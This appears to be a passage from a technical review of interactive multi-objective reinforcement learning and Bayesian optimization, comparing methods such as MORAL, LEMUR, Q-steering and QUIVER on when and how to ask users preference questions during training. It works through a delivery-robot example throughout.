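Choosing questions this way worked better than choosing them at random. Peschl and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid world where an agent can deliver parcels, help people and clean tiles. Each simulated user wanted a certain ratio between the three. With chosen questions, more answers brought the agent closer to that ratio, but with random questions, 50 answers gave a worse match than 25. The match became much worse when one answer in ten was random, but chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions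 with perfect answers.

In a smaller test, an agent had to lead six people out of a burning room and spend time at a fire extinguisher. The simulated user always preferred the run that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 answers, the agent consistently saved everyone. After 25, it spent more time at the extinguisher, 40 of the 75 steps, but saved 5.76 people on average. A method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher after 1,000 answers, though it had no demonstrations and no ready-made reward for the extinguisher.

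MORAL trains one policy, so it doesn't have to cover the front, but the user can only compare things the policy currently does. If the delivery robot always drives fast, no pair of runs will show how much energy it could save by driving slowly. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge the risk of local optima. They encourage the policy to vary its actions and suggest adding a separate exploration policy to produce more varied runs.

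Li and Guo's tests fit this concern. For the hopper user who wanted speed, MORAL scored 3,764, almost the same as CBOB's 3,779. For the user who wanted height, MORAL scored 239 and CBOB scored 5,413. Li and Guo attribute such gaps to learning weights instead of learning utility directly from return vectors. MORAL may also have scored lower because it had no second policy to use when the first failed to learn to jump.

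Each new user also needs a new training run. To show that MORAL could serve different priorities in the parcel world, Peschl and colleagues trained a separate policy for each ratio they tried, using 25 answers and 8 million steps per policy. The policies matched most ratios closely and together covered much of the convex part of the front. Asking during training would not have saved any effort for a designer who wanted all of those policies.

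### Steering towards a target point

In Q-steering, the user names an average result, and the agent switches between base policies to reach it. The user doesn't have to give weights or make comparisons. The idea goes back to *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001), which presents an agent that keeps its long-term average reward inside a target set, even when other agents or nature change the environment arbitrarily.

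Suppose the delivery robot already has policies B and C, and the user asks for a speed of 8 and an energy saving of 5.5. Using each policy for half the trips gives that average, though neither gives it alone. If the robot has made six trips with B and four with C, its averages are 8.2 and 5.2. It is too fast and saves too little energy, so it uses C next, which brings the averages to about 8.1 and 5.4.

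If the user then moves the target to (9, 4), the robot can switch to B immediately. No policy has to be dropped, and a badly chosen target affects only the trips made before the user corrects it. However, the robot can only switch between policies it has learned, so a target near A is no use until it has learned to drive that fast.

Switching between policies particularly helps users with minimum requirements. A user who needs an average energy saving of at least 5.5, and otherwise wants speed, gets a speed of 8 from the mixture but only 7 from C. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* reports that Q-steering and a related method, w-steering, performed substantially better than fixed policies without randomness. The mixture doesn't help users with linear utility, or those who care about every trip, since half the trips save only 4.

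The user has to name a target the robot can reach. No mixture of the five policies gives (9, 9), for example, which is one reason to show users a picture of the front while they choose.

In some methods called interactive, the user's answers do not affect training. In *Hypervolume-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yamamoto, Hayashida and colleagues (2019) first search for the whole front. The user then sees a solution and says which objective should improve, and the method adjusts the weights and offers another solution, for up to 100 adjustments. In the conventional method they use for comparison, the agent has to learn again after every change of weights. Searching first means each adjustment takes little computation, but the search for the full front has to be done before the user answers any questions.

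### Questions about the objectives themselves

So far, the user's answers have been about how much each objective matters. A learner can also ask questions during training because it doesn't know how to measure the objectives, and the answers to those questions don't necessarily narrow the front.

For example, a delivery company may want its robot to drive considerately but have no formula for measuring this. People can still compare two recorded trips and say which was more considerate. The learner can use many such answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how considerate any action is. The learner can then train policies for every tradeoff between considerate driving and speed.

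*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents Pb-MORL, which learns a multi-objective reward model from preferences, and proves that this approach can guide a learner to policies on the Pareto front. The proof assumes that preferences are consistent and transitive, so someone who prefers B to C and C to D also prefers B to D. The paper notes that real preferences may break these rules.

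Siddique et al. (2026), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a vector of rewards from preferences, but then train a policy to maximize one welfare function that balances efficiency and fairness. The designer chooses this tradeoff rule in advance, so the user gets no front to choose from.

By contrast, *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the choice open until the end. It learns a separate reward model for each of several teachers, who may be experts in different things. In a robot workshop, for instance, an ordinary operator can judge whether the robot placed an object correctly, but only an expert can judge long-term wear. Combining their answers in one model could obscure the expert's judgements.

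LEMUR starts with an exploration phase that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. This phase has a similar purpose to CBOB's seeding phase, but it only collects varied behaviour to ask users about and doesn't train policies for different tradeoffs.

The learner then alternates between asking and training. It shows each teacher pairs of short recordings from the exploration phase, updates that teacher's reward model, and trains a set of policies. Each policy has its own weights on the teachers' rewards. These weights start spread over the whole range, and the algorithm adjusts them to fill out the front. The teachers' answers never change the weights directly. At the end, each person chooses a policy from the set.

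A wrong answer can still distort a reward model, but LEMUR can correct much of the effect later. After every update, it recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, so the policies train on the latest estimate of each objective even when they use old experience. The policies also share this experience, which reduces the amount of training needed.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on a lunar lander, a hopper, a half-cheetah and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Of the methods they compared, LEMUR came closest on both objectives to an agent with access to the true rewards. Choosing questions actively rather than at random helped LEMUR only modestly, but it helped MORAL a lot. LEMUR's recordings come from an agent that deliberately tried many things, so random pairs of them may already be varied enough.

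To learn more from each teacher, the standard version of LEMUR requests some answers under tradeoffs slightly different from the teacher's own. A simulated teacher can do this exactly, but a real person might find it hard, because they would have to imagine caring a little more about energy than they do. Adikari and colleagues report that a simpler version without these answers still learns good compromise policies.

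LEMUR's set can also be narrower than the full front because it covers only the tradeoffs between its teachers. Suppose the delivery company has two teachers, one that gives speed a weight of 0.75 and energy saved 0.25, and another that gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Weighting the teachers equally gives a speed weight of 0.525, for which C is best. Any other mixture gives a speed weight between 0.3 and 0.75, so the set can include B, C and D but not A or E. A later user who cares almost only about speed would find nothing suitable in the set, even though no answer steered the training towards one teacher.

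## Deciding when the next question is worth asking

CBOB asks a question after a set number of training steps, even if the user's earlier answers have settled the choice. Other methods ask only when an answer is likely to be useful. They use different criteria for this, and only a few compare the benefit of a question with the benefit of more training.

### Fixed intervals

Ungredda and Branke (2023), in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, found very little work on when or how often to ask. Most of the interactive methods they reviewed fix the schedule in advance, for instance by asking about a random pair of solutions at regular intervals.

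The right number of questions depends on the user and the problem. Two answers from the delivery robot's user are enough to establish that B is best, so a schedule of forty questions would waste the user's time on the other 38.

One method in the review narrows the search when progress stalls. That might work badly for the simulated walker, because it might drop the fastest policies just before they improve.

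### Questions that planning cannot avoid

Interactive value iteration, which asked so many questions in Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, asks when it can't continue planning without an answer. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly goes through every state, picks the best action according to its current estimates, and updates those estimates. If the planner doesn't know how much the user values each kind of reward, it may not be able to tell which action is best. The interactive version first tries to infer the best action from the user's earlier answers and asks only if that fails.

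The planner can avoid some of these questions. Suppose it can't rank two actions, but a third action beats both. The original algorithm asks about the first two as soon as it compares them. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* presents a version that looks at all the actions before asking, so it skips that question. This version also asks the most informative questions first, because one answer may settle several other comparisons.

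A third change lets the planner make small mistakes early on. At round *t*, it rejects an action that could be better than another by at most e^{−*t*}. This margin shrinks quickly, and planning continues until it is almost zero, so the early mistakes don't affect the final policy.

The table shows the average number of questions in two tests. In one, the planner divided computing resources between two servers. In the other, it chose how strongly to prompt a person with dementia during an everyday task such as handwashing.

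| Version | Servers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| Looks at all actions before asking | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also asks the most informative questions first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also tolerates small early mistakes | 66.3 | 71.2 |

Waiting even longer may help more. In a preliminary test on random problems with 50 states, holding questions back for three rounds of planning reduced the number of questions to about 25. But the planner then has to keep every option it hasn't ruled out, and the number of options can grow very quickly.

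Even the improved planner eventually has to resolve every choice the user's answers leave open, including those that barely matter to the user. It also has the transition probabilities, so it never has to decide whether to spend time on training instead of asking another question.

### Disagreement between plausible models

A learner that doesn't know how its environment works can ask the user a question when its uncertainty leads to conflicting recommendations. Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé (2017) studied this in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between actions, called arms. Each arm gives random reward vectors with a fixed average. Their method, interactive Thompson sampling, learns about the arms and the user at the same time.

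The agent keeps one probability distribution over the arms' average rewards and another over the user's tradeoff weights. It samples a set of averages and weights from these distributions and finds the arm that would be best if those values were correct. Then it does the same with a second sample. It asks the user to compare the two arms only if they differ.

For the robot's five finished policies, with every *w* equally likely, two draws of *w* would lead to different recommendations 80% of the time. After the user chooses B over C, only A and B are left, and the recommendations differ half the time. After the user also chooses B over A, the recommendations are always the same, so the questions stop.

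Disagreement between draws doesn't show how much the choice matters, though. Policy C is best at *w* = 0.59 and policy B at *w* = 0.61, but at either weight their utilities differ by only 0.05.

Hayes and colleagues explain that interactive Thompson sampling assumes linear utility, while its successor, GUTS, can learn any continuous utility function. GUTS also skips a question if one of the two arms being compared dominates the other or if their rewards aren't yet distinguishable, and it leaves a minimum gap between questions. In 2020 experiments by Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, the number of questions grew much more slowly than the number of actions.

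### Comparing a question with another test

Ungredda and Branke directly calculate the value of asking a question in Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next design to test. Each test uses *c*_test of a shared budget, and each question uses *c*_ask.

The calculation starts with the expected utility of a design *x*, averaged over everything the learner still considers possible about the user's preference weights θ:

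*G*(*x*) = E_θ[ *U*(*x*, θ) ]

The best expected utility, *G*\*, is the highest value of *G*(*x*) over all designs. It is what the learner expects the user to get if it has to stop now and recommend something. A test or a question is useful if it is likely to raise *G*\*:

gain from a test = E[ *G*\* after the result − *G*\* now ] / *c*_test

gain from a question = E[ *G*\* after the answer − *G*\* now ] / *c*_ask

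A question about two outcomes has only two possible answers. If π is the probability that the user prefers the first, the expected value of *G*\* after the answer is

π × *G*\*(first preferred) + (1 − π) × *G*\*(second preferred)

A test can give any result, so the learner samples possible results from its model and averages over them. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Test a few designs spread over the whole space and fit a Gaussian process to each objective.
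2. Find the test with the largest gain per unit of cost.
3. Find the pair of tested designs with the largest gain per unit of cost from asking the user to compare them.
4. Carry out whichever has the larger gain, update the model and subtract the cost from the budget.
5. Repeat until the budget is gone, then recommend the design with the highest *G*(*x*).

The user only ever compares results that the learner has measured.

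### How the rule performed

Ungredda and Branke tested the loop on artificial problems with two objectives. Each objective was best at one point in a square, and moving these points further apart made the front wider. Each run allowed 30 tests and questions in total, and the simulated users never made mistakes. The results are averages over 200 runs.

They compared the loop with three schedules that fixed the number of questions in advance:

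- questions at regular intervals, about random pairs
- all the questions at the end, about random pairs
- questions at regular intervals, about the pairs with the largest expected gain

About four questions were enough on the narrowest front, because every good design there suited every user fairly well, but wider fronts needed more. The loop adjusted the number automatically and did at least as well as the other schedules, even when each of them used its best number of questions. The one possible exception was the widest front, where the third schedule might have improved further with more questions than the researchers tried.

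Choosing the pairs well made a clear difference. Timing mattered much less, since asking about random pairs at regular intervals was only slightly better than asking about them at the end. The experiment didn't test asking well-chosen questions at the end, so timing might matter more or less for them.

With the right number of questions, the third schedule did about as well as the loop, so the loop's main advantage is that nobody has to know this number beforehand. That could be valuable in practice, but these problems had just two design variables, and Ungredda and Branke did not vary the costs.

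### When two steps are worth more than one

The same calculation works for the delivery robot. Suppose B, C and D are finished, A is untrained, and all values of *w* are equally likely. Training would bring A to (10, 0), and the learner has this value in advance. Unlike a design, a policy isn't available until the learner has trained it, so *G*\* covers only the finished policies.

At first, C is the best recommendation, with an expected utility of 7. Now suppose the learner asks the user to choose between B and C:

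- With probability 0.4, the user chooses B. Then *w* is between 0.6 and 1, with a mean of 0.8, and B has an expected utility of 8.
- With probability 0.6, the user chooses C. Then *w* is between 0 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.3, and the best recommendation is D, with an expected utility of 7.5.

The average is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 7.7, so the question is worth 0.7. Training A first would add nothing, because A's expected utility is only 5 and the learner would still recommend C. The question about B and D is still slightly better, but the one about B and C shows a weakness of the rule.

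If the user chooses C, the rule works well. Asking about C and D next raises the expected utility from 7.5 to 7.67. The table shows what happens if the user chooses B.

| Next step | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Stop and use B | 8 |
| Train A | 8 |
| Ask about any two of B, C and D | 8 |
| Train A, then ask about A and B | 8.25 |

Training A alone doesn't raise expected utility because A and B tie at the mean *w* of 0.8, and asking another question alone doesn't help because B is already the best finished policy for every remaining *w*. But if the learner does both, users with *w* above 0.8 get A, which is worth 9 to them on average, and the rest get B, which is worth 7.5, so the overall average is 8.25.

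A rule that looks only one step ahead gives both actions a value of zero and misses this gain. Ungredda and Branke's loop breaks ties by asking a question, so the learner would use part of its budget on an answer that can't change anything.

The problem is less severe if the learner is unsure how A will turn out. If there were an even chance that A would reach (10, 1) instead of (10, 0), its expected utility in the good case would be 8.2. The expected gain from training A would then be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so training would go ahead under the rule.

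Planning the whole sequence would solve the problem completely, but Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) say in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* that this is intractable, and they also use the one-step rule.

In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) use Monte Carlo planning to decide when to ask questions. The planner simulates many possible futures and picks the action that does best on average. Their method found the best option significantly more often than methods that asked at fixed intervals. It has separate budgets for asking questions and trying options, so it can plan when to ask but not how many questions to trade for more trials.

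### Setting the prices

Dividing the gain by the cost favours whatever adds the most utility per unit of budget. For example, a question that costs 1 and adds 0.2 beats a test that costs 10 and adds 1, because ten such questions would add 2 if each were as useful as the first. Haltia and colleagues considered subtracting the cost from the gain instead, but argue this can favour expensive actions that give a poor return on the budget.

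They tested the rule on a different problem, in which the learner is given the utility function and uses an expert's comparisons to help predict how designs will perform. When the comparisons took few resources, the method did much better than testing designs without them. When they took many resources or were unreliable, the method mostly stopped requesting them and did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimization.

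*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) lets the learner choose between a test and two kinds of question. One is an ordinary comparison, and the other asks how much one option would have to change before the user liked both equally. For example, a robot user with *w* = 0.7 would say that C needs 1.67 more points of energy saving to be as good as B. Under linear utility, that answer determines *w* exactly, while choosing B over C shows only that *w* is above 0.6.

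Each test used 5 units of the budget, each comparison 1 and each adjustment 1.15. The 1.15 comes from a study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. The table shows how far the final recommendation fell short of the best possible utility on the two harder test problems, given as means and standard deviations over five runs with a budget of 500.

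| Method | WFG4 | WFG9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 2.43 ± 0.12 | 3.77 ± 0.91 |
| Only comparisons as questions | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| Only adjustments as questions | 2.24 ± 0.13 | 3.90 ± 1.5 |
| QUIVER | 2.14 ± 0.15 | 2.82 ± 1.4 |

QUIVER used about 92% of its budget on tests and asked about 36 questions, while the methods that used only one kind of question asked between 347 and 400. Burnat reports a 25% improvement on WFG9, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and five runs are too few to be confident in it. On DTLZ2, an easier problem, every method came close to the best possible result, so the questions were hardly needed.

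QUIVER also values tests and questions on different scales. It values a test by the expected increase in utility and a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the weights. Burnat argues that both measures are proxies for the same goal. But multiplying every score by ten would multiply the value of a test by ten and leave the value of a question unchanged, as long as the user's answers stayed the same. The balance between asking and testing therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units.

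Uncertainty is easier to measure than utility. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that calculating a question's exact value is generally intractable, because the learner has to update its beliefs for every possible answer. The paper uses the information in the answer instead. This helps in choosing between questions, but it can't show whether any of them is worth asking, since an answer can be informative without changing the recommendation.

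### Rounds of questions between experiments

Sometimes the learner can't switch freely between asking questions and running experiments, because an online experiment may take weeks and the user shouldn't have to wait for each result before answering the next question. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* therefore has the learner alternate between running a batch of experiments and asking the user a series of questions in a single sitting. The learner chooses each question based on the previous answers.

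The questions can be about predicted outcomes that no experiment has produced yet. For two outcomes **y**₁ and **y**₂, the score for asking about them is the expected utility of whichever the user likes better:

score(**y**₁, **y**₂) = E[ max(*u*(**y**₁), *u*(**y**₂)) ]

For the robot's policies, with every *w* equally likely, the pair B and D scores highest at 7.75, followed by B and C at 7.4 and A and B at 6.6. If the user makes no mistakes and the possible outcomes are known, the pair with the highest score is also the most valuable question. The score is much easier to calculate than the full expected gain, which matters when the user is waiting for the next question.

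When the learner doesn't know which outcomes are possible, the ideal version of the method evaluates each question together with the experiment that follows it. This would solve the robot's problem with A, because the learner could ask whether the user prefers B or a predicted policy at (10, 0), and train A only if the user prefers the prediction. The expected utility is still 8.25, but half the time the learner doesn't have to train A. The ideal version is too slow to compute while a user waits, so the method uses an approximation.

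The 2022 experiments also tested whether spreading the questions over several rounds helps. Each run had four batches of experiments and 75 questions. A simulated user answered either all 75 after the first batch or 25 after each of the first three, and chose the worse option 10% of the time. The problems had three to nine objectives and included two vehicle design tasks.

For methods that model outcomes and utility separately, the two schedules' results did not differ significantly. A method that predicts utility directly from the design did much better with three rounds, probably because it learns little about designs the user hasn't compared. The other methods learn how the user values outcomes, which they can apply to any new design.

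If interruptions are a burden, one round of questions may be enough. But the single round came after the first of four batches, so in both schedules the answers could guide all the later experiments. The comparison didn't test leaving all the questions until the end.

Later work has mostly improved the questions and the utility model but left the timing fixed. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) keeps the alternating stages. Its utility model assumes that more of any objective is never worse, and its questions cover only outcomes already measured.

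In *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025) consider problems whose objectives take little computation to evaluate. Their method can ask questions during the search or after the learner has estimated the front. At the end, it offers the user a short menu instead of a single recommendation, chosen to maximize the expected utility of the best option on it. The menu protects the user if their preferences are still uncertain after a few answers.

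Users can also choose when to answer. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that asks questions in the background while the search continues, and uses each answer from the next step onwards. The search never has to wait, but if the user answers late, it may already have used much of its budget on the wrong region.

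The learner may also have to produce something new before it can ask a useful question. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) counts the resources used to produce it as part of what asking requires. If new options take enough resources to make, it is best to make one at a time and compare it with an earlier one. For a robot, that would mean comparing a newly trained policy with one the learner has saved.

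### Why training is harder to value than a test

In Bayesian optimization, a test measures a design fully, apart from random error, but a unit of training moves a policy only part of the way to its final return. So a learner that applies the one-step rule to unfinished policies can make bad decisions.

Suppose each of the robot's five policies needs 40 units of training, and its returns grow in proportion to its training. The learner has given each policy 8 units and has 60 left, and asking a question uses one unit. Each policy is at a fifth of its final returns, so C has an expected utility of 1.4.

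One more unit of training on C would raise this by 0.175. The best question, about B and D, would raise it by only 0.15, because even the user's favourite policy is still poor. The rule therefore trains C, which puts C ahead of the others and makes a question even less valuable at the next step. The rule keeps training C until it is finished, without asking the user anything. At that point no single step would help, and the user gets an expected utility of 7.

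If the learner asked about B and C first and then finished the policy with the highest expected utility, the user would get 7.7. Two or three questions would identify the best policy, which would give the user 8, and the budget would easily cover the 32 units needed to finish it.

The rule goes wrong because it values a question by what the learner could deploy immediately, not by how the answer would redirect the rest of the training. Let *F*(*b*) be the expected utility of the best policy the learner could finish with *b* units left. A better measure of a question's value is

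value of asking = E[ *F*(*b* − *c*_ask) after the answer ] − *F*(*b*)

In the example, asking about B and C raises *F* from 7 to 7.7, so the question is worth 0.7 even though no policy is close to finished.

This measure requires predicting how every policy will turn out. If the predictions were perfect, the learner should ask all its questions before training. In practice, it faces the same tradeoff as with the single late question, because waiting improves the predictions but leaves less training that the answer can change.

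Bad predictions can make a question harmful. Suppose the learner predicts that B will reach (9, 4) and asks the user to compare it with C at (7, 7). A user with *w* = 0.65 chooses B, which would be worth 7.25 to them, over C, which is worth 7. If B then reaches only (9, 2), it is worth 6.55, and the user would have been better off with C.

Methods for bandits don't solve this problem, because an arm's average reward stays the same however often the agent tries it, so each trial makes the estimate more accurate. But training changes a policy's average return, so older measurements may be poor estimates of its current return.

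Each unit of training changes a preference-conditioned policy's behaviour for many preference weights at once, so the learner would have to predict the effect on all the weights the user might have.

A simpler rule could combine the disagreement trigger with predicted final returns. At regular checkpoints, the learner would draw several plausible sets of weights and final returns, and work out which policy it would train next under each. If it would choose B at both *w* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.75, it would keep training. If the choice differed between draws, and choosing the wrong policy would be worse for the user than having to answer a question, it would ask.

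## Experiments that compare asking during training with asking afterwards

To measure what timing contributes, an experiment has to keep the learner the same and change only when the user answers. Li and Guo compared CBOB with quite different learners, and Ungredda and Branke's schedules differed in how they chose pairs as well as when they asked. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, comes closer. This master's thesis from Delft University of Technology runs PGMORL, which trains whichever policies it expects to improve the front most, in three ways:

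- The user picks a favourite policy in every generation, and training concentrates on policies like it.
- PGMORL trains alone, and the user's favourite comes from whatever it finds.
- PGMORL trains alone, and the user then chooses from the finished front with the help of a guided selection method called E-NAUTILUS.

### How a choice limits training

Zeng leaves PGMORL's warm-up unchanged, because the first policies behave too erratically for a choice between them to mean much. In each later generation, the user sees the current front and picks a policy. PGMORL may then continue training only those policies that beat the chosen one, or come close to it, on every objective. The lower bound for each objective is

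ℓ(*z*) = *z* − δ√|*z*|

where *z* is the chosen policy's return on that objective and δ sets how far below it another policy may fall.

Suppose δ = 1 and the delivery robot's user picks B, at (9, 4). The bounds are 9 − 3 = 6 for speed and 4 − 2 = 2 for energy saved. B and C meet both bounds. The learner stops training A, D and E because A saves no energy, D is too slow, and E doesn't move.

The bound restricts only the policies that training starts from. PGMORL could still reach A by training B with more weight on speed. The user could then pick A, since they may choose any non-dominated policy found so far, even one outside the bounds.

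The formula depends on the units of the rewards. If the robot's scores ran from 0 to 1,000, B would be at (900, 400) and the bounds would be 870 and 380. C, at (700, 700), would now be too slow, even though the robot and the user haven't changed. So a designer would have to choose δ again for every new task.

### Guided selection from a finished front

E-NAUTILUS belongs to a family of methods that avoid asking users to give anything up. These methods start from the worst possible value of every objective and improve all of them step by step (DESDEO, *What is NAUTILUS?*). Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues (2015), in *E-NAUTILUS*, were concerned with problems that take a lot of computation and with how people behave when they choose. Their method computes the front before involving the user.

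With three rounds and three options per round, the robot's user might first see points a third of the way from (0, 0) to B, C and D. A user with *w* = 0.7 picks (3, 1.3), on the way to B. This rules out A and E, because each is worse than the chosen point on one objective. The next points are halfway from that point to the remaining policies, and the user picks (6, 2.7). Only B and C are at least as good as (6, 2.7) on both objectives, and in the last round the user chooses B.

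Zeng borrowed the rule that each choice should lead to something better. In E-NAUTILUS, the front already exists, so every step leads to a real policy. During training, there may not yet be a better policy to find, or the learner may be unable to find one.

### Final utility for three simulated users

Zeng used two simulated tasks. In the first, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on a hill, and the objectives are to save time and fuel. In the second, the half-cheetah has to run fast without using much energy. Three simulated users had linear utility functions that weighted the two objectives 0.5/0.5, 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7. In every generation, each user picked the policy with the highest utility.

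Training took 2.5 million steps for the car and 5 million for the half-cheetah, with three runs per user. Zeng plots the results without listing the final values. The table describes the best policy for each user when they answered during training, compared with PGMORL alone.

| User's weights | Car (time/fuel) | Half-cheetah (speed/energy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | Ahead early and at the end | Ahead in the first half, behind at the end |
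| 0.7/0.3 | About equal, ahead at the end | Clearly behind |
| 0.3/0.7 | Behind early, ahead at the end | About equal |

The differences on the car were small. Early results were poor for the user who cared most about fuel, probably because a car that saves fuel too early never learns to reach the flag. Its episodes then last longer and use more fuel. Zeng suggests the learner should learn to reduce time first, even for this user.

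On the half-cheetah, asking a simulated user during training often led to local optima. The user kept picking the same policy, the bounds excluded most alternatives, and several generations passed without improvement. In one run, no policy met the bounds and the population was temporarily empty. A real user might have noticed the lack of progress and picked a different policy.

### Steps needed to reach a target

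In a second test, Zeng set target scores and measured how many steps it took to find a policy that beat them. The simulated user picked the policy closest to the target instead of the one with the highest utility. Each method had five runs per target, with a limit of 5 million steps for the car and 7.5 million for the half-cheetah. The table gives the number of runs that succeeded and the average steps in millions. The published averages appear to count each failed run as having used the full step limit.

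| Task and target | Asking during: successes | Steps | PGMORL alone: successes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, balanced (−1, −1) | 5 | 2.45 | 5 | 1.97 |
| Car, time (−0.8, −1.2) | 5 | 2.93 | 0 | None reached it |
| Car, fuel (−1.8, −0.5) | 5 | 1.58 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Half-cheetah, balanced (5, −7) | 3 | 3.85 | 5 | 1.69 |
| Half-cheetah, speed (7, −20) | 1 | 6.23 | 4 | 2.65 |
| Half-cheetah, energy (1, −0.5) | 5 | 3.07 | 1 | 6.54 |

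The thesis concludes that asking during training tends to be faster, but it was faster for only three of the six targets. PGMORL alone was faster for both balanced targets. Zeng attributes this to the bounds. A learner can approach the middle of the front from several directions, for instance by training a policy for speed and then for energy, and the bounds block these routes. For a target nearer one end, the bounds save training that would otherwise go to the opposite end.

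The half-cheetah's speed target is the exception, apparently because runs got stuck. Asking users made failure more common but didn't slow the runs that succeeded. The one interactive run that reached the speed target must have taken about 1.2 million steps, while PGMORL's four successes averaged about 1.4 million. The three interactive runs that reached the balanced target averaged about 1.4 million steps, compared with PGMORL's 1.7 million.

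Five runs are too few to be sure of most of these differences. If the method made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 0 would occur about once in 126 comparisons, 5 to 1 about once in 21, and 4 to 1 about once in five. So the results for the car's time target and the half-cheetah's energy target are the strongest, and both favour asking during training. The evidence that asking gave worse results on the speed target is weaker, though the same pattern appeared in the utility test.

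### Against guided selection

Zeng also compared the final policies users got by answering questions during training with those they got by using E-NAUTILUS afterwards. On the car, neither method's final policies dominated the other's. On the half-cheetah, E-NAUTILUS generally gave the balanced user a policy that was better on both objectives. It also did better for the user who cared about speed, while asking during training did better for the user who cared about energy.

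E-NAUTILUS used only three rounds with three options each because PGMORL's fronts were small. On both tasks, it led the balanced user and the user with a weight of 0.7 on the first objective to the same policy. The front may have had no better policy for one of them, or the rounds may have been too coarse to separate them.

Each comparison combined the policies from three runs and removed the dominated ones. This hides the stuck runs, which matter to a user who trains only once and has no other runs to choose from.

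The thesis is a useful but small first test, with two tasks of two objectives each and simulated users whose linear preferences never change. Its results also apply only to one way of narrowing training. Zeng proposes loosening the bounds when progress stalls, which might prevent many of the failures, but did not test this. Despite the favourable conclusion about speed, Zeng expects methods that never ask users to produce better final policies or train faster in most cases.

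### When a target helps an evolutionary search

Researchers in evolutionary optimization have run larger experiments on a related question. In *Does Preference Always Help?*, Li and colleagues compared six algorithms that search near a user's target with three that search for the whole front. They ran each algorithm 31 times on each test problem, and the problems had between two and ten objectives. They set targets near the middle of the front and near one end. In each place, one target was easy to reach, one was on the front and one was out of reach.

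With two objectives, a target often helped little. Two of the three general algorithms easily covered the whole front, so they already had solutions near the target. Targets helped more as the number of objectives grew, because a population of limited size leaves wide gaps in a larger front.

How an algorithm used the target mattered as much as whether it had one. MOEA/D-NUMS, which concentrates its weights around the target before the search begins, was usually among the best. RMEAD2, which keeps moving its weights as the population changes, was often worse than the algorithms that had no target. Li and colleagues explain that fluctuations in the population can mislead it. g-NSGA-II favours solutions that beat the target on every objective or fall short on every objective. If the target is exactly on the front, no other point on the front qualifies, so the search can fail even with a perfectly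 chosen target.

When a user's target was near one end of the front, MOEA/D-NUMS could hardly find the endpoint itself. For the delivery robot, that would mean finding B for a user who wants A.

Li and colleagues also tested an unrealistic target, one better than the best possible value of every objective, on a problem with three objectives. Only MOEA/D-NUMS behaved as expected. Two algorithms produced solutions spread over almost the whole front, as if no target had been set, and three produced solutions along its edge.

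In all these tests, the user named the target before the search. In another test, a simulated investor set it three times while the algorithms searched for portfolios of shares in 58 companies. The first target was too ambitious, and the algorithms that used it found much the same portfolios as those that didn't. When the investor chose a more realistic target, the scores of two algorithms that used it, R-NSGA-II and PBEA, rose sharply. Li and colleagues note that part of this rise came from the scoring, which also used the new target. With three objectives, two of the algorithms that used no target were still competitive at the end, so correcting a bad target did not clearly beat searching for the whole front.

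### How the measure can decide the result

On the problems with two objectives, the general algorithms ranked well when the score covered all the solutions near the target, but worse when it measured only how close the best solution came. Neither score measures the user's utility. The choice of score especially affects comparisons of when to ask, because methods that ask afterwards produce a wider set of policies than methods that ask during training.

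Suppose three learners have trained policies for the delivery robot's user with *w* = 0.7, whose ideal policy is B at (9, 4). The first has trained all five policies to 90% of their final returns. The second has fully trained B and kept no other policy. The third also narrowed its training, but its policies stopped improving at (8, 3) and (7.5, 3.5).

| Policies | Utility of the user's favourite | Hypervolume | Average distance to (9, 4) |
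|---|---|---|---|
| All five, at 90% | 6.75 | 52.7 | 5.1 |
| B alone, finished | 7.5 | 36 | 0 |
| Two stuck near B | 6.5 | 27.8 | 1.5 |

Hypervolume ranks the full set first, although the user would be better off with the finished B. Average distance ranks the full set too low, below the stuck policies, even though the set contains a better policy for this user.

Zeng's results show the same bias. The average utility of all policies in the population was higher when the user answered during training, even in tests where the best policy came from PGMORL alone. All three interactive methods that Quadt and colleagues tested with four and five objectives would also have looked successful if judged only by averages, although their best solutions were worse.

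The score should be the utility of the policy the user deploys, which reflects both the training shortfall and the selection error. Zeng's main utility test scored the best policy in the population, which assumes that the user finds it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both arms should use the same learner and the same number of training steps, including the seeding phase, and a single limit should cover both training and questions. Zeng's interactive user answered in every generation, and the answers didn't count towards any limit, while the E-NAUTILUS user had three rounds. Part of any advantage for Zeng's interactive method could therefore come from the extra answers.

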